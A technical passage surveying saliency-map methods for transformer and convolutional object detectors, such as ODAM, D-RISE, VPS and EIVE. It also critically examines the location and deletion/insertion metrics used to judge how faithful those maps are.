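Grad-CAM works on the features at one layer of the network, usually late in the backbone. Let $A_{ijk}$ be the value of feature $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Y$ be a class score. Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over all $N$ cells and uses the average as that feature's weight:

$$w_k=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ijk}},\qquad H_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_{ijk}\Big)$$

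Averaging the gradients across positions suits an image classifier, which gives the whole photograph a single "cat" score. A detector scores each cat separately, and averaging discards the positional information needed to distinguish the cats. Suppose a feature that responds to fur has a value of 4 in one cell on each of two cats. The gradient of the left-hand cat's score is 0.6 in that cat's cell and 0 in the other's. If these were the only two cells, the average gradient would be 0.3, and both cats would get 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on a map that should explain only the left-hand cat's score.

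*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar category when applied to the convolutional detector YOLOv3. Zhao and Chan (2023) tested this problem with users in *ODAM*, showing them a heat map for one detected person in a crowded scene and asking them to draw a box around that person. With Grad-CAM maps, users chose the right person only 14% of the time.

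### ODAM

Zhao and Chan's own method, ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), keeps the gradient at each position:

$$H=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k}\Big)\odot A_k\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the whole grid of values for feature $k$, and $\Phi$ is a blur that smooths noise in the gradients. The blur's width depends on the size of the predicted object. Without the blur, the left-hand cat in the example now gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the other cat gets 0. Users chose the right person 94% of the time with ODAM maps.

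$Y$ can be any number the detector outputs, so ODAM can produce one map for the class score and one for each side of the box. On FCOS, a convolutional detector, the class maps mostly covered the middle of the object and the box maps covered its outer parts.

The box maps depend on a choice of sign. FCOS predicts the distance from a reference point to each side of the box, so features with a positive effect push that side outwards. These features tend to lie at the object's extremes, while features that pull the side inwards lie further inside. Zhao and Chan keep the positive effects. Users in another study ranked these maps as the best explanation of the box, which suggests that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model. In DETR, a larger left or top coordinate makes the box smaller, so the same formula would select features that pull those two sides inwards unless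 we reverse the sign.

ODAM is fast, taking about 2 milliseconds per explanation on FCOS. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so we can't use it to determine what the detector would do if the cat's ear vanished.

### D-RISE and VPS

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, actually hides parts of the image. It treats the detector as a black box:

1. Make a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, and keep each square with a probability of one half. Enlarge the grid to cover the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. Repeat this 5,000 times to get 5,000 masks.
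2. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
3. Compare all the new predictions with the original detection and record the highest similarity.
4. Add up the masks, weighting each by its similarity.

The similarity between the original detection $t$ and a new prediction $j$ is

$$s(t,j)=\mathrm{IoU}(b_t,b_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

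where $b$ is a box, $P$ is a list of class probabilities and $O_j$ is an "objectness" score, which some detectors output to indicate that a box contains an object of any class. The factors are multiplied so that one poor match is enough to make the similarity low. If a mask leaves the cat's head visible, the best prediction might have an IoU of 0.9 and a class match of 0.95, for a weight of about 0.86. If another mask hides the head, the values might be 0.6 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.30. Over thousands of masks, the head builds up a higher total than the wall.

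DETR has no objectness score, so the last factor drops out. The class term compares only the proportions between probabilities, so 0.9 for "cat" and 0.09 for "dog" match 0.1 and 0.01 perfectly. Unless we count "no object" as one of the classes, a prediction can lose most of its confidence and still count as a good match.

Every pixel is visible in about half of the masks, so even an irrelevant pixel collects about half of the total weight. Random sampling also leaves speckles in the background. But D-RISE assumes nothing about where the evidence should be, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often used things outside the box. Ski poles helped them detect skis, and taps helped them detect sinks, although annotators hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink.

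*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaces random masks with a search. Its method, VPS, divides the image into about 100 patches of similar colour. It then ranks them one at a time, always adding the patch that most increases the sum of two scores. The "clue" score is high if the detector can find the object from the chosen patches alone, and the "collaboration" score is high if the detector can't find the object once those patches are removed.

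### ODAM on DETR

Zhao and Chan applied ODAM to DETR and several convolutional detectors. In their examples, DETR's maps concentrated more on the extremities of objects and left out more of the rest than the other detectors' maps did. They think this is probably because DETR treats the image as a set of patches and makes its predictions with a transformer.

The comparison is suggestive but not well controlled. It used DETR's features from the end of the backbone, but the other detectors' features from a later module that DETR lacks. The paper's examples show that the choice of layer changes how concentrated and smooth a map looks. The maps also combined the class and all four sides of the box by taking the highest value at each point, so they don't show whether the extremities mattered for the class.

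Zhao and Chan then compared ODAM's maps with DETR's attention maps. They call the decoder's maps "self-attention", but these are cross-attention maps, because they run from each prediction's query to the image. For each object, the single cross-attention map highlighted the extremities on all sides, as Carion and colleagues had found, but couldn't show which extremity mattered for which side of the box. ODAM produced a separate map for each output. For a zebra, the map for the right side of the box highlighted the zebra's right-hand parts.

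The class maps instead mostly resembled the encoder's self-attention, which sometimes covered the object and sometimes spread to its surroundings, such as the bed around a remote control. When the attention spread, ODAM highlighted less of the surroundings than the attention did. Zhao and Chan conclude that DETR doesn't necessarily use every feature it attends to.

This gives moderate support to the idea that DETR's decoder attends to an object's extremities to place its box. ODAM accounts for value vectors and later layers, which the attention map omits, and still highlights the edges. Zhu and colleagues' pixel gradients for Deformable DETR showed a similar pattern. The support for reading a cross-attention map as evidence for the class is much weaker, because ODAM's class maps resembled a different kind of attention.

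ODAM is also less independent of attention than it appears. Its gradients pass back through the decoder's cross-attention, where a cell's effect on the weighted sum, through either its value or its key, is proportional to its attention weight. A cell that gets almost no attention, either directly or through other cells in the encoder, will therefore tend to be dark on the ODAM map too. Some agreement between the two maps thus follows from how the gradients are calculated. Like the earlier observations about extremities, the observed agreement is based on a handful of pictures, without any scores for DETR.

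### Tests of where the map falls

Researchers use several scores to compare explanation maps, and three of them concern location.

The **pointing game** counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies inside the object's annotated box or outline. The score is the share of hits over many objects. Even a random point often scores a hit on large objects.

The **energy pointing game** measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the annotated region. A high score means that most of that value is on the object.

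**Compactness** measures how far the map spreads around its brightest point $\hat x$, relative to the height $h$ and width $w$ of the object's box:

$$\mathrm{Comp}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_x S_x}\sum_x \frac{S_x\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\frac14(h^2+w^2)}}$$

Here $S_x$ is the map's value at point $x$, and a lower result means a tighter map. The result does not measure whether the map is in the right place, so a single bright dot in an empty corner would get a perfect 0.

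A map that fills the predicted box with one colour, slightly brighter at the centre, scores a hit in the pointing game and 100% in the energy version if the box is right. Its compactness is about 0.58, where lower is better. Zhao and Chan report 92%, 73% and 1.36 for ODAM on FCOS with COCO images. The filled box does better on all three measures, but we could draw it without looking inside the detector or even at the photograph. The map would be the same whether the detector had recognised the cat by its ears, its fur or the couch underneath it.

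Annotated outlines make the test slightly harder for the filled box, because part of the box is background, but restricting the test to correct detections strongly favours it. Chen and colleagues restrict the test this way because location scores rest on the assumption that the detector relied on the object, and *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) does the same for a faster search method.

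A faithful map can also fail these tests. Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot elsewhere in a test image, the detector could detect a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. Here we know roughly what the detector learned to use, and it isn't part of any hydrant. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about any model that relies on context.

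### Tests of what the detector used

**Deletion** removes pixels or patches from the highest map score to the lowest and records the detector's output after each step. A smaller area under the curve of these outputs is better because it means the output fell quickly. **Insertion** starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

For a detector, metrics such as deletion have two versions. The class version measures confidence in the target class, and the IoU version measures how well the predicted box overlaps the target box. A map can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, if removing a cat's paws ruins the box but leaves the "cat" label intact, a map that highlights the paws should score better on deletion for IoU than for class.

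A good deletion score shows that the detector's output depended on the highest-ranked parts, given what was still visible. A good insertion score shows that those parts were enough to recover much of the output. The two scores can differ when evidence is redundant. If either the face or the tail is enough to identify the cat, showing the face first gives a good insertion score, but removing the face may change little while the tail remains.

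Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the values in a saliency map. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, progressively shrank the bright area of one map without changing the ranking. The versions looked quite different but had identical deletion and insertion scores. These tests therefore can't show that a region twice as bright is twice as important.

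Xiang and colleagues ran the four methods on the standard DETR with COCO images, as competitors for explanations built from its attention weights:

| Method | Insertion, class / IoU (higher is better) | Deletion, class / IoU (lower is better) | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Compactness (lower is tighter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 13% | 11% | 7.8 |
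| ODAM | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 60% | 26% | 5.9 |
| D-RISE | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 59% | 9% | 7.8 |
| VPS | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 28% | 17% | 7.6 |

VPS did best on insertion, but the brightest point of its map was on the object only 28% of the time. ODAM and D-RISE were nearly equal on every test except energy and compactness, where D-RISE's background weight probably hurts it. ODAM took 0.17 seconds per object, D-RISE 18 seconds (with 2,000 masks) and VPS 63 seconds. On Grounding DINO, a detection transformer that accepts text descriptions, Chen and colleagues reported a pointing game score of 99% for VPS. A method's score on one detector is evidently a poor guide to its score on another, although Xiang and colleagues also used half as many patches as Chen and colleagues.

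Maps can even become less faithful as they become better localised. Zhao and Chan trained a version of FCOS with an extra loss that encourages separate ODAM maps for separate objects. The share of the map inside the box rose from 73% to 80%, but the deletion and insertion scores both got slightly worse. They suggest a trade-off, because a map that clearly singles out one object leaves out the context.

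Using these tests to judge masking methods is also somewhat circular. VPS's two scores are nearly the same as insertion and deletion. When Chen and colleagues used only the clue score, insertion stayed at 0.54 but deletion worsened from 0.04 to 0.08. With only the collaboration score, deletion stayed at 0.04 but insertion fell to 0.36. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduces another masking method, expects such methods to do well for this reason. VPS's lead shows that its search finds patches with large effects, but it is not independent evidence that its map is the better explanation.

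The area under a deletion curve also depends on the detection's starting confidence. If one detection starts at 0.95 and another at 0.55, and both lose the same proportion of their confidence at each step, the first has the larger area. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections with similar starting confidence.

It would also help to run the filled box through these tests, breaking ties inside the box at random. Removing a cat's pixels in any order should eventually hide the cat, so the filled box might do reasonably well. If a method can't beat the filled box on deletion, we have learned little from it beyond the detector's own output. None of the detector comparisons described here includes this control.

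### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion and insertion is that they feed the network images unlike those it was trained on. If we cover the cat's head with a grey patch and the confidence falls, the cause might be the missing head or the unfamiliar patch.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered photographs fell from 77% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 64%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

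They therefore retrain the model after removing the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. If accuracy still drops, those pixels held information that the remaining ones couldn't replace. But the retrained model is a different model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy it can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images, which isn't the same as the information the original model used. Hooker and colleagues also trained five models for each combination of method and removal level, which would take a lot of computation for a model that trains as slowly as DETR.

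Retraining creates another problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the object's class. For example, a giraffe-shaped hole suggests that the image contained a giraffe. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a network on the masks alone. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The paper proposes filling the holes with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes their outlines harder to detect.

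Other responses to this problem change what replaces the masked pixels. Gomez and colleagues compared a classifier's internal representations of altered and normal images. With 40% of an image masked, its representation was already far from the normal ones. Blurring seemed to shift the representation less than masking did. They suggest that the problem arises partly because classifiers are built for images that always contain an object. This should matter less for DETR, since most of its queries output "no object" on any ordinary image, but a grey patch is still an unusual input.

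The choice of replacement can determine which explanation scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images with replacements that included noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed heavily with the replacement, and it was similarly unstable for vision transformers.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids large holes by removing one patch at a time and ensuring that the model has learned to handle such images. This makes the test fairer but can't reveal evidence that matters only in combination. *F-Fidelity* (2024) tests the evaluation methods themselves. It damages one explanation by known amounts, so the correct ranking of the damaged versions is known in advance, and checks whether an evaluation method recovers that ranking. Its own method did so more reliably than earlier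 ones.

In a transformer, blocking all attention to a patch is a cleaner way to remove it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with using coloured patches on a transformer that classifies breast scans. With black patches, the best explanation had a deletion score of 0.346 and a random ranking had 0.355, so the test barely distinguished them. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The authors argue that the black patches disrupted the model so much that their location hardly mattered.

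DETR could use attention masking fairly easily, as it already blocks attention to the blank padding around smaller images in a batch. But blocking the cells on the cat's ear would only test whether the detection depends on those cells, because the convolutional backbone has already spread information from the ear's pixels to the cells next to them. RF-DETR is a better candidate because its backbone is a transformer that starts from separate patches. If we blocked a patch from the first layer onwards and stopped the decoder from sampling its vector, no information from its pixels could reach the prediction.

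## Can the attention weights alone serve as the explanation?

A map built only from attention weights needs no extra passes through the detector, which has already computed the weights. Explaining a detection with ODAM takes an extra backward pass, and D-RISE has to run the detector thousands of times. The attention map leaves out the value vectors and the mixing in the encoder, but this may hardly matter if the map still highlights the pixels that the detection depended on. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, tested this by removing pixels, and both concluded that attention alone can match or beat slower methods.

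### Six cameras and no encoder

*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studies SpatialDETR, a detector for self-driving cars. It predicts 3D boxes from the images of six cameras around the car. Each query attends to all six images at once, so one query can collect information from two cameras that each show part of the same truck.

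They compared five kinds of map:

- the last decoder layer's cross-attention, averaged over heads
- the average over all heads and all six layers
- the maximum over all heads and layers
- each attention weight multiplied by its gradient, then averaged over heads and layers without the negative values (they call this Grad-CAM)
- the 2021 relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

The maps were tested on the validation set of nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. In a deletion test, pixels were covered with the image's mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and the detector's overall accuracy was recorded. The test was then repeated starting with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case accuracy should stay high for longer if the map is good.

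All five maps beat a random ranking. The maximum over layers and the gradient-weighted attention did best, followed by the average over layers. The last layer alone and the relevance method did worse. The paper's abstract states that raw attention outperforms the other methods, but in its results the gradient-weighted map shares the top position with the best raw map. The best raw map clearly outperforms the relevance method, and raw attention uses less memory and running time than both gradient methods.

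SpatialDETR is an easier test for raw attention than DETR would be, because it has no encoder. Its queries attend directly to the backbone's output, so no self-attention has moved information between cells beforehand. Without an encoder, the relevance method also has less to trace. Beemelmanns and colleagues suspect that the method doesn't suit a network with only a decoder.

Beemelmanns and colleagues added up the maps of all confident queries and measured accuracy over the whole dataset, so their test can't show whether a map explains one particular detection. Covering the objects in a street scene will make a detector miss them, so any map that marks where the objects are should do fairly well, possibly even one made by filling in all the predicted boxes.

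The study's pictures help explain why the last layer did poorly. For a pedestrian, each of the six layers concentrated on a different part of the body, with a preference for the lower torso and legs. The layers also concentrated on different parts of cars, trucks and construction vehicles. A map of one layer therefore missed parts that the query had attended to in earlier layers.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. When all the weights were random, the maps showed nothing recognisable. With a trained backbone and a random decoder, the maps were very noisy, but some relevant objects still stood out. The team concluded that the maps passed the check, and the results show that the trained decoder matters. They also suggest that the backbone's features can make an object bright on the map even when no query has learned to detect it.

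### How EIVE builds a map for one object

End-to-end Instance-specific Visual Explanations (EIVE), a method Xiang and colleagues published in 2026, makes a separate map for each object and works on detectors that are already trained. The user supplies a target, consisting of a class $c$ and a box $b$, and the method then takes five steps.

1. It gives every query in the last decoder layer a score, which is the query's probability for class $c$ multiplied by the IoU between its predicted box and $b$. The query with the highest score represents the object.
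2. It follows this query back through all six layers and takes its cross-attention map from each one. It rescales each map so that the layers are comparable. Call the result for layer $l$ $M_l$.
3. It computes the same score, class probability times IoU, for the chosen query's prediction in each layer. (DETR's training applies the loss after every layer, so every layer has a usable prediction.) Dividing these scores by their sum gives the layer weights $\bar w_l$.
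4. It combines the six maps in two ways, with a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean.
5. It multiplies the two results cell by cell, takes the square root, and stretches the map to run from 0 to 1.

In symbols, with a small constant $\epsilon$ that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, steps 4 and 5 are

$$S_{\text{arith}}=\sum_{l}\bar w_l M_l,\qquad S_{\text{geom}}=\exp\Big(\sum_{l}\bar w_l\log(M_l+\epsilon)\Big),\qquad S=\sqrt{S_{\text{arith}}\odot S_{\text{geom}}+\epsilon}$$

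The geometric mean is meant to remove cells that are bright in only a few layers. Suppose two layers have equal weight. One cell has a value of 0.20 in both layers, and another has 0.39 in one layer and 0.01 in the other. Both cells have an arithmetic mean of 0.20, but their geometric means are 0.20 and 0.06. The square root of the product of the two means is 0.20 for the first cell and 0.11 for the second.

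Taking the geometric mean over layers is nearly the opposite of taking the maximum, which did so well on SpatialDETR. If each layer attends to a different part of a pedestrian, the maximum keeps every part, while the geometric mean darkens any part that only one layer attended to. Xiang and colleagues also keep the arithmetic mean so that these parts don't vanish completely.

### Results on five detectors

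Xiang and colleagues tested EIVE on COCO against ODAM, D-RISE, VPS, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Each pair below gives EIVE's score, then the best score among the other five methods.

| Detector | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 85% / 60% | 77% / 26% | 0.229 / 0.238 | 0.730 / 0.768 |
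| Conditional DETR | 89% / 77% | 80% / 35% | 0.224 / 0.206 | 0.297 / 0.290 |
| DAB-DETR | 90% / 72% | 81% / 32% | 0.055 / 0.061 | 0.180 / 0.173 |
| Deformable DETR | 99.6% / 75% | 92% / 30% | 0.387 / 0.310 | 0.321 / 0.314 |
| DINO | 73% / 82% | 76% / 35% | 0.318 / 0.281 | 0.322 / 0.317 |

EIVE took 0.04 seconds per object on DETR, about a quarter of ODAM's time, while D-RISE took 18 seconds. These times exclude the original run of the detector. The gap between EIVE and D-RISE is smaller in crowded images, because D-RISE can use one set of masked runs for every object. For someone explaining a few detections, ODAM's extra 0.13 seconds per object matters little, so EIVE's speed is mainly an advantage over masking methods.

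EIVE has a large lead on location except on DINO, where ODAM scores nine points higher in the pointing game. Xiang and colleagues don't explain this exception. The 99.6% on Deformable DETR is partly due to the design of deformable attention, which starts from sampling points near the predicted box.

The results are much closer on the tests of what the detector used. EIVE has the best class insertion score on three of the five detectors and the best IoU insertion score on all five, with its widest lead on Deformable DETR (0.48 against 0.29 for ODAM). It has the best class deletion score only on DETR. ODAM is slightly ahead on Conditional DETR, D-RISE on DAB-DETR, and VPS on the other two.

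These deletion gaps are small, and the paper gives no error bars. On DINO, for example, EIVE, ODAM, D-RISE and VPS all score between 0.317 and 0.325. The score depends far more on the detector than on which of these four methods is used. On DETR, none of them brings the area under the deletion curve below 0.73, so the class confidence stayed high through most of the deletion even when the most attended regions were removed first.

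Xiang and colleagues also ran the test on ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The results are much the same, with EIVE leading on insertion and a masking method slightly better on deletion for Deformable DETR. On Cityscapes, however, the insertion test hardly works for DETR. EIVE's class score of 0.0109 is the best of the six methods, just ahead of VPS at 0.0108, but the detector evidently recovered almost nothing until nearly the whole image had been restored.

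Xiang and colleagues explain the deletion results by suggesting that VPS highlights broader regions, including some of the context, so removing them takes away more evidence at once. That seems reasonable, but it points to a problem with EIVE. If removing the context lowers the detector's confidence, the context was part of the evidence, and a compact map that omits it is an incomplete explanation.

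### What the comparison can and can't establish

Xiang and colleagues scored only correct detections, where the class was right and both the confidence and the IoU with the annotated box were above 0.5. For all methods, they used the annotated class and box as the target, not the detector's own prediction. This affects EIVE more than it might seem to, because the target also sets the layer weights. A layer whose predicted box fits the annotation better counts for more in the map, and the location tests then compare the map with that same annotation. The effect is probably small for correct detections, since the two boxes are similar. But the scores tell us nothing about how well EIVE would explain a false alarm, which has no annotated box. (The paper does show attention maps for a few misclassified objects, without scoring them.)

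EIVE also gives only one map per object, so the same map is used to explain why the object was classified as a cat and why its box ends where it does. Zhao and Chan describe attention as a bottom-up signal, which shows the features that the network generally responds to and that correlate with the query. ODAM is top-down in their terms, because it starts from a chosen output and works back to the features. EIVE uses class and box to choose its query, but after that the outputs affect the map only through the six layer weights. A single map can score well on both the class and IoU tests only if the two outputs depend on roughly the same pixels.

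#### The missing baseline

Xiang and colleagues left out the most obvious alternative, the 2021 relevance method. It did much better than the last layer's raw attention in the COCO outline test, but worse than raw attention combined over layers on SpatialDETR. We can't infer from these results which method would do better in a deletion test on DETR, because the COCO test measured overlap with outlines and SpatialDETR has no encoder.

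Xiang and colleagues may also have put the gradient methods they did include at a disadvantage. They computed ODAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at the end of the backbone, before the encoder, while EIVE's weights apply to the encoder's output. Zhao and Chan had found that the choice of layer changes how concentrated an ODAM map looks. Computing the maps at the end of the backbone also leaves out the finer grids that Deformable DETR and DINO take from earlier stages.

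So the experiment compares EIVE with particular versions of competing methods and doesn't isolate what gradients add. To isolate that, we would multiply each of EIVE's attention weights by its gradient and run both versions through the same tests. Beemelmanns and colleagues came close to this on SpatialDETR, where the gradient-weighted map and the best raw map both ranked at the top. In the sign test by Liu and colleagues, on models that answer questions about images, multiplying by the gradient made a large difference. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for single detections in DETR.

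#### The last layer does most of the work

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of decoder layers in the map. These are some of the results for DETR on COCO:

| Layers combined | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Pointing game | Energy pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.224 | 0.740 | 82% | 75% |
| Last two | 0.216 | 0.751 | 83% | 74% |
| Last three | 0.226 | 0.733 | 83% | 76% |
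| All six | 0.229 | 0.730 | 85% | 77% |

With only one layer, the arithmetic and geometric means are essentially the same, and EIVE reduces to the plain cross-attention map. That map already has a pointing game score of 82%, against ODAM's 60%, and a better deletion score than any rival method. Adding the other five layers improves the results slightly.

This result supports the general idea of using attention weights as an explanation, because the simplest possible attention map gets most of the benefit. It gives less support to the fusion procedure, at least on DETR. It also differs from the result for SpatialDETR, where the last layer alone was among the weaker options. DETR's layers may attend to more similar places than SpatialDETR's do, or the difference may come from the tests.

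The last layer can do so well here and still reach only 5.6 AP in the outline test because an outline has to cover the object, while the energy score measures only how much of the map is inside it. Attention to an object's extremities can therefore get a high energy score but a low outline AP.

#### A sharper map or a better one?

Fusion appears to matter much more on Deformable DETR. Xiang and colleagues compared four ways of combining the layers on COCO:

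| Combination | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Compactness (lower is tighter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.5% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 99.5% | 74% | 0.84 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 99.6% | 81% | 0.73 |
| Both (EIVE) | 99.6% | 92% | 0.51 |

On its own, weighting the layers by their class probability and IoU gives slightly worse energy and compactness than a plain average. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the last two rows. This comparison has no insertion or deletion scores, so we don't know whether the more concentrated map is any more faithful.

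A high energy score is doubtful evidence that attention weights alone can explain a detection, because we can raise the score without changing which pixels the map ranks highest. Suppose three cells inside the box have a value of 0.25 each, and five cells outside have 0.05 each. The energy score, which is the share of the total inside the box, is 75%. Squaring every value increases the contrast and raises the score to 94%. The order of the cells doesn't change, so the pointing game, insertion and deletion scores don't change either.

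Something like this may be happening in EIVE's final step. Apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$, the combined map lies between the arithmetic and geometric means in every cell, yet its energy is surprisingly far above that of both. The constant $\epsilon$ under the square root may be the cause. If it is large compared with the product of the two means, stretching the result to run from 0 to 1 leaves a map nearly proportional to the product rather than its square root, which would be much like squaring the map. The pointing game score, which contrast can't affect, hardly changes between the four versions.

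The same caution applies to the comparison with other methods. D-RISE's energy on DETR is only 9% partly because its maps have low contrast, whereas the softmax in attention exaggerates differences between cells. The pointing game is the fairer of the two location tests here, and EIVE's lead in it is smaller but still substantial.

On Deformable DETR, EIVE's location scores are close to those of a correctly predicted box filled with one colour. Such a box explains nothing about the detection, so at these scores location tests can't distinguish a good explanation from a filled box. The filled box might also do well on insertion, because restoring the pixels inside it brings back the whole object.

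### Training attention to stay on the object

If the detector's attention falls outside the object, we could also change the detector. The usual training loss doesn't directly penalise attention to the background, so Xiang and colleagues add a term that does.

After the usual matching, each annotated object has one query in each decoder layer. The new loss term divides that query's attention into a part near the annotated box and a part far from it. Attention inside the box counts fully as near, and the far penalty grows smoothly with distance outside it. At a quarter of a box width beyond the side edge, attention counts as 78% near and gets a far penalty of 0.05. At a full box width, it counts as 2% near and gets a penalty of 0.96. The loss is the negative logarithm of the near part divided by the sum of the near and far parts. If 70% of the attention is inside the box and the rest is very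 far away, the loss is 0.36. If 95% is inside, the loss is 0.05.

The term treats all positions inside the box equally, so the query can still attend mostly to the cat's ears and paws if that lowers the ordinary loss. In Deformable DETR, the term can also move the sampling points, because their positions are learned.

Xiang and colleagues trained DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR with and without this term. The results at the larger of two image sizes were:

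| Detector and dataset | AP | Energy pointing game | Insertion, class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB-DETR, COCO | 40.4 → 40.5 | 80% → 88% | 0.176 → 0.224 |
| Deformable DETR, COCO | 38.2 → 39.6 | 79% → 94% | 0.327 → 0.357 |
| DAB-DETR, ExDark | 37.0 → 38.1 | 89% → 95% | 0.240 → 0.327 |
| Deformable DETR, ExDark | 31.0 → 31.9 | 86% → 93% | 0.284 → 0.303 |

The rise in energy was to be expected, because the training loss and the energy score measure nearly the same thing. The loss rewards attention in or near the annotated box, and the score is the share of the map inside the annotated region. The rise shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the maps became better explanations.

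The insertion scores are more informative because the loss doesn't include them, and they rose in every case. But they don't prove that the maps are more faithful, because the two versions of each detector are different networks. The new one may need less context to recognise an object, in which case its insertion score could rise with any map that highlights the object. Running ODAM on both versions would help to separate the effect of a better map from that of a changed detector. The training experiments also include no deletion scores. Zhao and Chan's training for better separated ODAM maps made insertion and deletion slightly worse, so an improvement isn't guaranteed.

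The gain of 1.4 AP for Deformable DETR suggests that some of its attention to the background was harmful, or at least that guidance from boxes helps the attention converge sooner. But the baseline was fairly weak. The pretrained Deformable DETR that Xiang and colleagues used in their main comparison had 47.0 AP, and EIVE's energy score on it was already 92% without any attention training. The new term may not help a detector that strong. For DAB-DETR on COCO, the gain of 0.1 AP could easily be noise.

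DAB-DETR also got worse on small objects in all four of its comparisons, counting both image sizes. On ExDark at the larger size, for example, its small-object AP fell from 8.7 to 5.2. A small object has few pixels, so detecting it may depend more on its surroundings, and penalising attention to them could then reduce accuracy. This explanation is only a guess, because Deformable DETR shows no such loss.

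A detector can also have this concentration built in. *DETR Doesn't Need Multi-Scale or Locality Design* (2023) adds a bias to a DETR's full cross-attention, based on each cell's position relative to a box. In the example maps, attention stays on one object with the bias but spreads over several similar-looking objects without it. The complete model reached 60.0 AP on COCO, against 58.6 for DINO, so concentrated attention is compatible with high accuracy. But when the design pushes attention towards a box, we learn less about the image evidence from finding attention there.

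### A classifier built around its attention

Xiang and colleagues argue that a detector's attention already explains its output. In *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) instead designed a network in which attention has to determine which answer the network gives. Their model, INTR, identifies the species or type shown in an image, for example one of 200 kinds of bird. It uses DETR's backbone, encoder and decoder but doesn't predict boxes.

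In INTR, Paul and colleagues replace the object queries with one learned query per class, such as the bird species Painted Bunting. Each query collects information from the image through cross-attention. INTR then multiplies each resulting vector by the same learned vector $w$ to get that class's score, and predicts the class with the highest score.

The shared $w$ is the important part. In a simplified model with one cross-attention step, the score for class $c$ is

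$$\text{score}_c=\sum_n \alpha^{(c)}_n s_n,\qquad s_n=w\cdot v_n$$

where $\alpha^{(c)}_n$ is the attention that class $c$ gives to cell $n$, and $v_n$ is that cell's value vector. The cell scores $s_n$ are the same for every class. Two classes can therefore get different scores only if they attend differently.

If three cells have $s_n$ of 4, 1 and −1, a class with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 3.2, and a class with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 scores 0.8. The first class can win only because more of its attention is on the first cell. This answers the objection that Serrano and Smith and others raised for text classifiers, where large changes to the attention often left the prediction unchanged.

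Paul and colleagues also built a variant, INTR-FC, in which every class has its own vector $w_c$. All classes could then attend to the image in the same way and still get different scores, because $w_c$ can differ between classes. In the bird images they show, INTR-FC's attention maps differ less between heads and are less consistent across images of the same species.

DETR is like the variant in this respect. Its class module applies separate weights for each class to the same query vector, so "cat" and "dog" share one attention map for any given detection, and that map can't explain why the label is "cat" and not "dog". The argument for INTR applies better to differences between queries, because all of DETR's queries use the same output modules. But object queries also differ before they attend to anything.

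That last problem affects the full INTR model too. Its decoder has six layers, with residual paths and feed-forward networks that the simplified formula leaves out. A class query's own vector can pass along the residual path and combine with the image information in a feed-forward network, which could treat the same information differently for each class. In principle, INTR could therefore separate two classes with identical attention weights. How much it does so is an open question, which we could test by giving every class the same attention weights in a trained INTR and measuring how much accuracy remains. The encoder also mixes information between cells, as in DETR, so even a weight that decides the answer may not show which pixels mattered.

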